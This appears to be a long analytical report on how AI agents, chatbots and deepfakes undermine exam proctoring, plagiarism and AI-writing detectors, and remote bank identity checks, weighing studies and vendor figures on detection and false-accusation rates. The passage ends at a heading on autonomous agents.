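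Cursive Technology's *Yes you can detect AI agents in your LMS* takes the opposite view (an LMS, or learning management system, is a course platform). Cursive recorded how three AI browsers behaved on such a platform and chose several measures that set them apart from people. It sells detection software, so it also has a commercial interest. Detection rates for other screens varied so much between agents that success with three browsers would be weak evidence of success with a fourth. Moh's own technical colleagues looked for students who submitted work very quickly, but found that agents could change their behaviour too easily for this to work.

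Blackboard wants the makers of agents to sign the requests their agents send. If the large companies agreed, a university could see when a student was using one of their products. That would probably catch most students who cheat on impulse, but not someone running an open-source agent that doesn't sign its requests.

#### Changing the assignments

Another response is to set work that agents cannot do, but this is getting harder. *AI can complete 'almost' all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says* (Spitalniak, 2026) covers a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that wants teachers to be able to change their courses without year-long reviews. Mills's own writing course asks for drafts, personal experience and shared notes on the readings, but she thinks an agent could still complete much of it.

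The University of Georgia's *Assessment in Online Courses in the Age of AI Agents* (2026) recommends short conversations in which students explain their submitted work. The university has also built a prototype that uses AI to question the student and passes the transcript to a teacher. The university argues that a student who delegates to another AI "cannot navigate the conversation without genuine understanding". That seems doubtful if the conversation is typed, since language models are good at answering questions in text. The university acknowledges that it has not yet validated the tool.

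### Locked-down browsers

A locked-down browser addresses a narrower problem than a log does. It was designed to stop students from leaving the exam page to search the web or open their notes. The same restriction can stop an agent on the exam computer, because the agent has to run as a program or browser feature. It does nothing about answers that reach the student in some other way. If a student reads them from a second device, the browser records that the student stayed on the exam page throughout.

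The University of Missouri System's *AI testing threats and countermeasures* rates six exam settings against five kinds of AI use. Two pairs of settings have identical ratings, so the table below combines each pair. LockDown Browser is a widely used secure exam browser. Honorlock is a remote proctoring service, which the university rated with its browser-blocking feature, BrowserGuard, turned on.

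| Exam setting | AI browser extensions | AI built into browsers; AI agents | Covert use of AI; smart glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the room, on paper | Defeats | Defeats | Makes difficult |
| In the room, Canvas | Vulnerable | Makes difficult | Makes difficult |
| In the room, LockDown Browser | Defeats | Defeats | Makes difficult |
| Online, Canvas | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Online, LockDown Browser | Defeats | Defeats | Vulnerable |
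| Online, Honorlock with BrowserGuard | Defeats | Defeats | Makes difficult |

"Defeats" means the setting should completely prevent access to the tool. "Makes difficult" means the setting should significantly reduce use of the tool, even if a supervisor may find that use hard to spot. "Vulnerable" means detection is unlikely in many cases.

The ratings for stopping agents depend on control over the computer, while the ratings for hindering a person with a hidden source of answers depend on supervision of the room. No setting defeats hidden AI use, not even a paper exam with a supervisor in the room.

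The University of Missouri System cites no tests for these ratings, so they appear to be the judgement of its staff. It also contradicts the table in its written summary, where it says LockDown Browser makes covert AI use difficult online as well. The table is more plausible on this point, since nobody is watching the room. It also fits the university's separate advice to teachers, which is to use Honorlock for online tests and LockDown Browser for tests taken on computers in a classroom.

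There is some evidence for one of the "defeats" ratings. In September 2025, the University of Missouri System (2025) reported that it had worked with Honorlock to stop students from continuing an exam while Google's homework button was open. That block covers one feature of one browser. But the University of Twente in the Netherlands tested LockDown Browser and another exam system in two experiments in 2016 and 2017, and found that students could get round both in many ways. LockDown Browser may have improved since then, but "defeats" is a strong word when the University of Missouri System has not shown that its measure works against agents in general.

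### Proctoring by camera

Proctoring software also records the student and the room, and checks for signs that the student is getting help, such as talking, looking away, leaving the room or sitting beside someone else. A student who asks an AI model instead of a knowledgeable friend can get answers silently, with no second person on camera. The student still has to look at the answers, but honest students also look away to think or to work on paper. If an agent fills in the exam, the camera shows the right student alone in a quiet room, and only the restrictions on the computer can expose the agent.

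#### The Twente trial

During the pandemic, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues at Twente tested how well one such product, Proctorio, caught human cheats. Proctorio scores each student's behaviour for suspicion. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, they describe a small seeded test (see the section on testing screens) in which 30 computer science students sat a mock exam. The researchers told six students to cheat and five to act nervously, while the other 19 behaved normally. Six staff members then reviewed the recordings without knowing who had done what.

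| | Cheating students (6) | Honest students (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 0 | 0 |
| Suspected by a human reviewer | 1 | 1 |

Bergmans and colleagues conclude that the software's detection rate is very close to zero. Six cheats are too few to establish that, and the true rate could be as high as about 39%, but the suspicion scores strengthen their case. Another Dutch university recommends that staff always review the 20% of students with the highest scores. Under the default settings, that would have included one of the six cheats, about as many as a random 20% of students would include. The researchers, who knew who had cheated, then adjusted the settings for each cheat in turn, but three still fell outside the top 20%.

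Human review did not make up for this. Reviewers found watching whole recordings so boring that they began clicking through the moments the software had highlighted instead. They gave the lowest-scoring recordings only a spot check. They were therefore less likely to look closely at a cheat whom the software had rated as normal.

These students were unusually skilled, could compare ideas and had nothing to lose, so they were probably harder to catch than most. But an earlier informal trial had suggested that the software could barely detect old-fashioned methods such as cheat sheets either. When Motherboard asked Proctorio about the results, a spokesperson pointed to three other studies with larger samples. Those studies relied on surveys or statistical models of cheating rather than controlled experiments, so they cannot show how many known cheats a product catches.

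#### Deterrence

A screen that catches few cheats may still discourage cheating. Most of the Twente students thought that proctoring would prevent cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues compare proctoring to a placebo. They cite a study of two online courses in which average scores fell by 10 to 20% after the teachers introduced proctoring in 2018, which suggests that many students had been cheating before. Another study they cite found a gap of only 3% between supervised and unsupervised students and attributed it to anxiety about the camera.

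*Online proctored assessment during COVID-19* looked for signs of cheating in grades from a Dutch economics programme. Under online proctoring, grades remained closely related to measures of students' skills and preparation, and the author found no increase in suspicious patterns. This is mildly reassuring about the period before capable chatbots, but it provides little evidence about the present, because much of the deterrent was the awkwardness of cheating, which AI has reduced.

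#### Honest students under suspicion

In the Twente trial, the software recorded outside noise as suspicious sound and flagged restless students for looking away. None of the 24 students who didn't cheat scored high enough for the software to flag them overall, but with so few students, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 12%. The human reviewers wrongly suspected one person.

Reviewers in the trial wrongly suspected one honest student in 24. If 50 of the 1,000 students in an exam cheated, reviewers with the trial's rates would suspect about 8 of the cheats and 40 of the 950 honest students, so five out of six suspicions would be wrong. Each rate comes from a single case, and real reviewers could do much better or worse. Still, when most students are honest, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false accusations than correct ones if a university acts on flags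 without other evidence.

Suspicion also affects online courses that don't monitor students by camera. The University of Missouri System warns its teachers that they can no longer be certain a human did the work in an online course, and that paranoia threatens teaching at least as much as AI does.

### Test bodies that ended most remote exams

Two large testing bodies have decided to stop relying on remote supervision for most candidates. One is the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has nearly 260,000 members. According to ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, it stopped selling remote sittings of its on-demand exams on 4 November 2025 and moved the exams it holds in fixed sessions to test centres from March 2026. Candidates in countries without a centre can still sit exams remotely, and the diploma in sustainability remains remote everywhere.

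ACCA cites concern about security "as technology evolves" and does not mention AI. But its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the *Financial Times* that the sophistication of cheating was outpacing safeguards and that AI had brought the problem to a "tipping point", according to City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears*.

The other body is the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, the main admission test for American law schools. In February 2026 it announced that almost all candidates would have to use a test centre from August. Krinsky, in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, says the change is meant to improve security and reduce technical problems. Remote candidates were about 40% of the total but had most of the scores that the council held for security reasons. Even if "most" means barely more than half,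 a remote candidate was at least 1.5 times as likely as a test-centre candidate to have a score held. A held score is not proof of cheating, and an honest candidate may wait a long time to receive one.

LSAC did not name AI as a reason either. Krinsky (2025), in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*, announced that the council would suspend online tests in mainland China after October 2025 because companies were selling cheating services for the LSAT and other standardised tests. The decision is evidence that remote supervision had trouble stopping organised human cheats, but only weak evidence about AI agents. Neither ACCA nor LSAC has supported its announcement with a figure for how many cheats remote supervision missed.

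The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales also reported more cheating but still allowed some online exams, according to The News' *World's biggest accountancy body reins in online exams over AI misuse*. Test centres do not remove the risk. Krinsky writes that in-person testing "is not a panacea", which is consistent with the Missouri ratings for hidden AI use in a supervised room.

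### Who loses access

The strongest argument for remote exams is that some people cannot easily get to a test centre. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reports complaints from ACCA students that Northern Ireland has only one centre and that Devon and Cornwall have none. One student described a 280-mile round trip. Others said that many people had cheated in remote exams, and blamed this minority for spoiling the option for everyone else.

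LSAC's head of test operations says in *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026) that 93% of the domestic candidates who took the November 2025 test lived within an hour of a centre and 99.7% within three hours. Krinsky explains in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* (2026) that LSAC lets people test remotely if they live more than 180 miles or three hours' travel from a centre, so the remaining 0.3% could qualify for an exception. The 6.7% who live between one and three hours away normally have to make the trip.

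ACCA offers disabled candidates adjustments at its centres, while LSAC decides case by case whether an approved adjustment works better remotely. For instance, a candidate who needs a human reader takes the test at home because the reading would disturb others in a test centre. A person now watches every remote candidate live.

These exceptions are workable for an exam that a candidate takes once or a few times, but attending a course in person every week is much harder. Mills notes that 57% of the courses offered by California's community colleges in 2023 were fully online, and that many of their students have jobs or families that keep them from coming to campus regularly. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a return to supervised or handwritten exams would be hardest on working adults and disabled students. The University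 of Georgia acknowledges that live conversations are also difficult for carers, people at work and students in other time zones. A college could limit the burden by requiring attendance only for one or two exams that decide most of the grade, and leaving the rest of the course online and unsupervised.

Remote proctoring also keeps some people from taking exams. Van Halem and van Klaveren, in *The effects of implementation barriers in virtually proctored examination*, randomly assigned Dutch students to an exam on campus or one with remote proctoring. Six times as many students took the exam on campus as took it remotely, because the proctoring software caused so many technical difficulties.

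## Plagiarism checks and AI-writing detectors

When a student writes an essay at home, the university can only check the finished text, usually with text-matching software that looks for copied passages. Some institutions have added an AI-writing detector, which estimates whether a language model wrote the text. Turnitin, whose marking software universities use around the world, offers both. Both give the teacher a percentage, so the two results are easy to confuse.

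### How text matching works

Text-matching products differ in detail, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. The software removes formatting and punctuation from the document.
2. It cuts the text into short, overlapping sequences of words. With five-word sequences, the first covers words 1 to 5, the second covers words 2 to 6, and so on.
3. It looks up each sequence in an index of web pages, published articles and essays that students handed in earlier.
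4. It joins neighbouring matches into passages and calculates a similarity score.

A simple version of the score is

similarity score = words inside matching sequences ÷ all words in the document

Suppose the index contains a web page with these two sentences: "Yeast turns the sugar in dough into carbon dioxide gas. The gas forms bubbles that make the bread rise." They have 19 words, which make 15 overlapping five-word sequences. A student copies them but changes "bubbles" to "pockets". The five sequences containing that word no longer match, but the other ten do and cover 18 of the 19 words, so the score is 95%.

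Another essay explains the same process in different words: "Bread rises because yeast feeds on sugar and gives off carbon dioxide. The trapped gas then pushes the dough upwards." No five words in a row match the web page, so the score is 0%, whether a student or a language model wrote the sentences.

Newly written text rarely matches existing text at length because a sentence can be put together in so many ways. Even with only ten sensible choices for each word, a writer could produce ten billion different ten-word sequences. Quotations, references and stock phrases do match, so honest essays often score a few per cent on plagiarism checks.

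A low plagiarism score used to be decent evidence that a student had done the work, because students short of time usually copied. The main exception was an essay bought from another writer, which cost money and took time to arrange. A language model can now write new text in seconds, so a low score is much weaker evidence, though the teacher's report looks the same as before. If students switch from copying to AI, the average score in a class may fall, which a teacher could easily mistake for growing honesty.

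### AI answers in a real exam

In the summer of 2023, researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-written answers to their own department's psychology exams without telling the markers. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes how they used 33 fake student accounts to hand in 63 submissions written by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The take-home exams covered five modules, and real students handed in another 1,134 submissions.

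The markers flagged four of the 63 AI submissions, so 94% went undetected. Only two of the four flags mentioned AI. The researchers had made detection fairly easy by handing in the model's answers almost unedited.

The undetected AI submissions also scored higher than the real students' work, on average by just over half a degree class, or slightly more than five percentage points. Only 16% of student submissions beat the median AI grade in the same module. The AI did worse than students in the one final-year module, but that module had only three AI submissions, so this is weak evidence that harder courses were safer.

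Markers saw a similarity score for the essays but not for the short-answer exams. They flagged none of the 17 AI essays, compared with four of the 46 short-answer submissions. These numbers are too small to show that the scores reassured the markers, but they provide no evidence that text matching helped.

Some of the real students may also have used GPT-4, since they worked unsupervised and had internet access. If GPT-4 raised their grades, the AI's advantage over unaided work was larger than the study found.

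GPT-4 is now several generations old, but later evidence from English universities supports the same conclusion. Their regulator, the Office for Students, conducted research with over 300 students and staff between June and September 2026. *Making AI work for students* (2026) concludes that students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without having the knowledge being tested. This conclusion is based on conversations and published literature, so it does not provide a newer detection rate to compare with Reading's 6%.

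### Borrowed ideas in new words

Text matching can also miss plagiarism in AI-written work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to compare 50 AI-written research documents with existing work. The experts judged that 24% either paraphrased an earlier study, matching its method step by step, or borrowed significantly from one. These documents did not credit the original sources.

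These documents had passed the plagiarism checks built into the systems that produced them. In separate experiments, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model plagiarise ideas deliberately, and automated detectors were poor at catching it. A text-matching program compares words, so it finds little when a document describes someone else's method in new sentences.

The 24% represents 12 documents, so the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. These experts were probably better at finding overlap than those in earlier studies, because they searched specifically for it, while the earlier experts were asked to judge how novel AI-written ideas were. A journal editor who relies on a similarity score does not have experts doing this search.

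### How AI-writing detectors work

An AI-writing detector does not look for a source. It estimates whether the text itself resembles the output of a language model.

One method measures how predictable the words are. A language model reads the text and assigns a probability, p, to each word given the words before it. Perplexity combines the probabilities of all n words:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

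If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. Replacing the last word with one that has a probability of 1/1,000 raises the perplexity to about 11.2. Language models tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text. The detector GPTZero combines this measure with "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across the text.

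The other common method is to train a program on many examples of human and AI writing until it can tell them apart. Pangram and Originality.ai work this way.

A text-matching report shows the teacher the passage and its apparent source side by side. The teacher can check whether the student copied, and the student can point out that the passage is a properly credited quotation. An AI-writing detector's score comes with no source document to compare, so an honest student who is flagged has little evidence to dispute.

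### How accurate the detectors are

Early detectors were poor. OpenAI's caught only 26% of AI-written text, and the company later withdrew it, as Scarfe and colleagues recount. The best commercial detectors have since improved greatly.

AI detectors differ so much in accuracy that a general statement about them means very little. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors with RoBERTa, a free open-source one. According to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests*, Pangram almost never flagged human writing or missed AI writing in medium and long texts. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 1% of longer human texts. A 2025 brief from BFI, Jabarian and Imas's research institute, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, reports that RoBERTa wrongly flagged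 up to 78% of human text.

The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reports that all three commercial tools were less accurate on passages of fewer than 50 words. Operators can change the confidence threshold at which a detector flags a text. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide how many false accusations it will tolerate, then compare detectors at that level.

The human texts in the comparison were reviews, blogs, news, novels and CVs. None were student essays, so a university cannot assume that the same error rates apply to coursework.

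Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested the versions of the same three commercial products available in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established authors, all from before ChatGPT. Three leading language models wrote the AI texts, some from a short, ordinary request and others in imitation of a particular author. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" human and AI writing as a miss.

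| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Ordinary AI text missed | Imitations missed | Imitations of scientific writing missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% | 18% | 29% |

All three detectors caught nearly all the ordinary AI text. They missed many more of the imitations, and did worst on scientific writing, the tested genre most similar to much university work. Of the 19 human passages that Originality.ai wrongly flagged, 16 were fiction.

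Even with no false flags among 495 passages, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.6%, and the uncertainty is larger still because the passages came from only 99 authors. Epoch AI also notes that companies can update their detectors without notice, so a university may be using a different version from the one researchers tested.

#### Text that is partly human

Most students who use AI-written text in their work edit it first. In the UK survey *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), 25% of undergraduates had edited AI-generated text before using it in assessed work, and 12% had included such text directly. Good detector results on unedited AI text therefore cover only some of what a university receives.

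Luckhurst (2026), in *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content*, describes a test in which the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays through Turnitin's detector. Some were written by humans, some by AI, and some by a mix of the two. The detector flagged none of the human essays, but it could not accurately measure how much of the mixed essays was AI-written.

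A university that treats a detector's percentage as a measure of guilt may misjudge students. The same percentage could come from one fully AI-written section or from light AI editing throughout, and the course rules may allow one but not the other. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in survey answers, where existing detectors did much worse on text that a model had only polished. The Decoder reports that GPTZero and Originality.ai were vulnerable to software that disguises AI text, while Pangram was less vulnerable.

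#### Writers who learned English later

In 2023, concern about detectors centred on people writing in a second language. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work* reports that early detectors classified more than half of the essays by non-native English students as AI-generated. This is probably because people with smaller vocabularies use common words in familiar patterns, which makes their writing more predictable (lower in perplexity).

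Newer detectors that do not rely on perplexity may have less of this bias, but a low overall error rate does not show that they do. Epoch AI's human samples came from well-known writers, and its results do not separate those who learned English later. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, published by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, cites a study that found no false positives in 160 real student assignments, but concludes that false-positive rates vary widely between tools and samples and are worst for students who learned English later. A university with many international students would need to test its detector on samples of their writing that are certain to be human.

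### What a 1% false-positive rate means

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low. If a university checks 10,000 honest essays, however, it will wrongly flag about 100.

As with exam proctoring, the share of flags that are wrong depends on how many students cheat. If a detector catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 100 human-written ones, one flag in ten is wrong when students hand in 1,000 AI essays, and more than half are wrong when they hand in only 100.

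An average error rate can also hide large differences between students. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 honest essays come from students writing in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 5.5% of these but only 0.5% of the rest. It then flags 55 essays by second-language writers and 45 by other students. The overall rate is still 1%, but second-language writers account for more than half of the wrongly flagged essays and only a tenth of all the essays.

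If detector errors were random, a student who submitted 20 honest essays during a degree would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag. But errors probably recur for students whose style resembles AI writing. A disciplinary panel may see a second flag as confirmation, although it could be the same mistake repeated.

Flags on individual sentences need even more care. Turnitin said in 2023 that its detector had a false-positive rate of 4% for single sentences. At that rate, a teacher should expect an average of two or three flagged sentences in an honest 60-sentence essay.

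### Misconduct cases and what students report

Official figures for AI misconduct are far smaller than the number of students who say they use AI. Stephenson and Armstrong's survey covered 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025 and was sponsored by Kortext, a company that supplies AI study tools. It found that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work and 12% had included AI text directly, up from 8% in the previous survey and 3% in the one before.

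Universities' own counts vary widely. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* gives figures for Glasgow and Queen Mary, and Imperial College London lists its own cases in *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI*. The Durham figure comes from the student newspaper article *No AI-related misconduct referrals since 2023/24* (Tobias, 2026).

| University | Academic year | AI cases | Outcome |
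|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | 2023–24 | 130 suspected | 78 penalties, with some investigations unfinished |
| Queen Mary, London | 2023–24 | 89 suspected | 89 penalties |
| Imperial | 2023–24 | 4 | 2 proven |
| Imperial | 2024–25 | 14 | 12 proven |
| Durham, central committee only | 2024–25 and 2025–26 | 0 | None |

In 2023–24, Glasgow recorded more than 30 times as many cases as Imperial. Glasgow has more students, but far fewer than 30 times as many. Much of the difference probably comes from how hard each university looks for cases, what it counts as a case and who records it. Durham's count of zero also excludes any cases that departments handled themselves.

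The BBC's *Are Scottish students using AI to cheat their way to a degree?* reports that Scottish universities accused more than 600 students of misusing AI in one year, 121% more than in 2023. Students may have cheated more, but staff may also have become more suspicious or kept better records.

#### Why AI use is not the same as misconduct

Durham had around 21,150 students in 2024–25. If they resembled the undergraduates in the survey, about 2,500 had at some point put AI text directly into assessed work, but no AI case from that year or the next reached the central committee.

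Durham's courses can ban AI in an assessment, allow it in specific cases, allow it generally or require it, so the same use of AI can break the rules in one module and follow the instructions in another. The survey also asked whether students had ever done something, while a university counts cases by year. For both reasons, it would be wrong to conclude that Durham missed 2,500 cheats.

The 94% figure is even weaker evidence of cheating, because the most common uses were asking AI to explain a concept (61%) and to summarise an article (49%), which many teachers would accept. Students disagree about which uses are acceptable. About 15% thought it acceptable to include AI text directly, slightly more than the share who had done so.

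Self-reports can also be too low, since students have a reason to hide cheating even in a survey. To measure misconduct, researchers would need to know what each student did and which rule applied to that piece of work. The Office for Students says universities usually cannot prove whether a student followed their AI policy. Still, it is hard to believe that nearly everyone who handed in AI text had permission, so the official counts almost certainly miss a lot of misconduct, but there is no way to tell from them how much.

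### Whether universities should use detectors

At Durham, which uses no detectors, a case begins when a member of staff becomes suspicious of an assignment. Reading's markers caught four of 63 AI submissions, whereas the detectors in Epoch AI's test missed at most two of 297 ordinary AI passages. The comparison is rough, because the texts and models differed and the Reading markers were grading rather than looking for AI. Markers' suspicions also lead to false accusations, and nobody knows their error rate.

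Some people who have examined detectors therefore favour the better ones. In Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*, Jabarian discusses how schools can use detectors responsibly to protect academic integrity. Wheeler (2026) recommends Pangram in *Pangram is good* but calls false accusations the biggest concern.

Detectors may discourage cheating too. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 42% of students said the risk of an accusation made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier. But that risk also affects honest students. One described avoiding certain words in essays in case they "might flag up as AI", and another worried constantly about detectors but had never used AI to write an assignment.

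The case against detectors is strongest when a university uses a score to punish someone. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the student ombudsman for England and Wales criticised universities that had relied too heavily on detection software, and that some students won their appeals. The ombudsman told universities to consider the tools' limitations and possible bias against international students. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) calls on universities to stop using detectors as primary evidence until the tools have been independently validated.

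The University of Oxford's *The question of AI detection* says that the university does not endorse any detector for academic decisions, and attributes the problem with detectors to the way language works, not just to technical limits. This view may be too pessimistic about unedited AI text, which the best products now identify very well. It is more persuasive about edited text, because even a perfect detector could not show whether the student had done enough of the work.

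Josh Fleming, the Office for Students' director of strategy, also considers detectors too unreliable for disciplinary use. 凤凰网's *英格兰高校监管机构警告AI作弊，要求大学增加纸笔考试与口头答辩* (2026), a Chinese report of a *Financial Times* story, says he wants universities to design assessments that make cheating impossible. The regulator is urging universities to hold more in-person exams, presentations and oral exams, and has threatened to fine those that fail to prevent AI misuse. Fleming praised the University of Bath for holding some exams without AI and designing other assessments on the assumption that students will use it.

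A reasonable compromise is to let a good detector prompt a conversation about an essay but not decide a case. The university can then ask for drafts and notes and have the student explain the argument. Because the detector still influences which students are questioned, the university should check whether it flags particular groups disproportionately.

Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities and found that they depend increasingly on declarations, oral exams and admissions, with fewer safeguards than student unions might expect. Oral exams can also give the wrong result, because an honest student may freeze under questioning and one who used AI may have studied the essay closely enough to defend it.

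## Remote identity checks and video interviews

A bank that opens accounts online has usually never met the applicant, but anti-money-laundering rules require it to find out who that person is, a duty banks call "know your customer" (KYC). The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global standards on money laundering, expects banks to use "reliable documents, data or information from independent sources". The phrase appears in FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2025), which examines how AI weakens such checks.

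### The chain of checks

Online KYC usually includes at least a document check and a comparison of the applicant's face with the document, according to the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026). Other checks come before and after these two.

| Link | What the bank wants to know | Human limit it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Whether the passport or licence is genuine | A good forgery takes skill, time and materials |
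| Selfie match | Whether the applicant is the person in the document's photo | A person has one face |
| Liveness check | Whether a live person is in front of the camera | Nobody can lend their moving face to someone else |
| Live video interview (sometimes) | Whether the applicant responds as the real person would | An impostor has to keep up the act in real time |
| Account monitoring | Whether the money moves as expected for this customer | Running many accounts by hand takes labour and leaves patterns |

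*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, sets maximum error rates for some of these checks. Document software may accept at most 10% of fraudulent documents, and fewer than 7% of attempts to impersonate someone with a fake face may succeed. Multiplying the two figures suggests that under 0.7% of fraudsters would get through.

But a fraudster seldom has to beat every check. Someone who puts their own photo on a forged passport is a live person whose face matches the document, so only the document check can catch them, and up to 10% would pass. If the passport is stolen, the document is genuine and only the face checks can catch the fraud. This is one reason to also confirm the details with the issuing authority or another reliable source, which NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* recommends as a defense against both forged documents and invented identities.

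Honest applicants do have to pass every link. NIST lets document software reject up to 10% of genuine documents, and face matching up to 1% of genuine matches. If the liveness check rejects another 5%, the limit in a recent US government test, and the errors are independent, the share of honest applicants who pass all three is

0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.85

About 15% of applicants would fail at some step. NIST requires a way for them to complain. It also recommends "trusted referees" to help applicants who cannot complete the usual process, for example because they are homeless or have a disability.

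### Fakes shown to the camera and fakes fed into the data

In a presentation attack, a fraudster shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photo, a mask or a video on a screen. In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds the fake into the data that the bank receives.

Liveness checks rely on the applicant being physically present, but an online bank sees the applicant only through a phone or computer that the applicant controls. The bank has to establish both that the face is live and that the image came from a real camera. NIST considers liveness detection some protection against injection, where an attacker replaces the camera feed with a fake, because the fake still has to look alive. However, NIST does not consider it enough to stop every such attack.

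### Independent tests of the first three links

The best independent evidence comes from the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, in which the US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products at a facility in Maryland. The department set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each kind of error, and the table shows how many products met at least the minimum. The document results come from Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* and the liveness results from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* (2026). Active liveness checks require the applicant to do something, while passive ones analyse the image without giving instructions.

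| Check | Products tested | Accepted few enough fakes | Rejected few enough genuine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 | 8 |

Only one document-checking product met the minimum on every measure. Another rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. One product rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fakes, so a document it approved was more likely to be fake than one it rejected.

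Selfie matching did better. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 products met all the minimum standards, although three rejected more than half of genuine matches. Impostors who were demographically similar to the person in the document raised the median product's false-match rate 11-fold, and only seven products kept that rate acceptable. A low error rate measured on random strangers can therefore overstate the protection against someone who chooses whom to impersonate.

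Liveness products varied even more. Paravision's passive product let through 1.7% of attacks and rejected under 0.5% of genuine people. Idemia Public Security's active product let through 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine people. A third product stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine people.

If 100 of 10,000 applicants present a fake face, Idemia's product would catch about 97 of them and wrongly stop about 475 honest people. Paravision's would catch about 98 and wrongly stop fewer than 50. Paravision, which has an interest in promoting passive checks, reports that the department found higher error rates among older users in some active systems.

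The department did not name the products, so the named results come from companies that identified themselves, and those with poor scores had little reason to. Results also varied widely in an earlier round. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes four systems that stopped every attack and one with an 88% error rate on screens and printouts, compared with a median of 2%. With this much variation, a bank can learn little about its own liveness check from how such checks typically perform.

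All these liveness results concern fakes shown to the camera, so they are weak evidence about injection. Injection has a separate European testing specification, CEN/TS 18099.

### What is known about the attacks

The Cybercrime Atlas, a research project hosted by the World Economic Forum, examined fraudsters' tools, collecting 17 face-swapping tools and eight injection tools that people had discussed on darknet forums, Telegram and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five of the 17 face-swapping tools could swap faces in real time, and only three of those could feed the result into a live identity check. About 11 of the 17 were for entertainment and other creative uses. Most of the injection tools struggled to stay synchronized with random prompts, and most seemed unable to defeat modern KYC systems reliably.

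The evidence on face-swapping is thin because the researchers relied on the tools' own documentation and websites and did not test them. People who sell tools to fraudsters may exaggerate what the tools can do. The researchers also did not check the injection tools against every commercial KYC product. Yet the World Economic Forum's summary describes some tools as "capable of undermining digital KYC", a stronger conclusion than documentation can support. However, the tools have had more than a year and a half to improve since the collection ended in April 2025.

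Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* reports that the security company Group-IB recorded 8,065 attempts to get past one institution's liveness checks for loan applications between January and August 2025, or about 33 a day. All were injection attacks using AI-generated images. The count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded, and one persistent group could have made thousands of them. It would also leave out any fakes that nobody detected.

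Most other figures come from companies that sell identity checks, and they measure growth:

| Vendor | Vendor's own figure |
|---|---|
| Entrust | Injection attacks up 40% in a year |
| Jumio | Injection attacks up 88% in a year, reported in 2025 |
| iProov | Injection attacks up 783% in 2024 |
| iProov | Injection attacks on Apple's iOS devices up 741% in 2025 |

The first figure is from Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) and the last from The Paypers' *iProov's 2026 Threat Intelligence Report flags surge in AI-driven identity attacks*. The World Economic Forum cites the other two. Each vendor sees only its own customers, and a percentage doesn't show how many attacks occurred or how many succeeded. A rise can also reflect better detection. One of Entrust's charts shows suspected injection attacks jumping in late 2023–24 and then levelling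 off through 2024–25, a less dramatic trend than its headline figure suggests. The vendors are probably right that injection has become more common, but their figures don't reliably show how fast it is growing.

### Human fraudsters and autonomous agents

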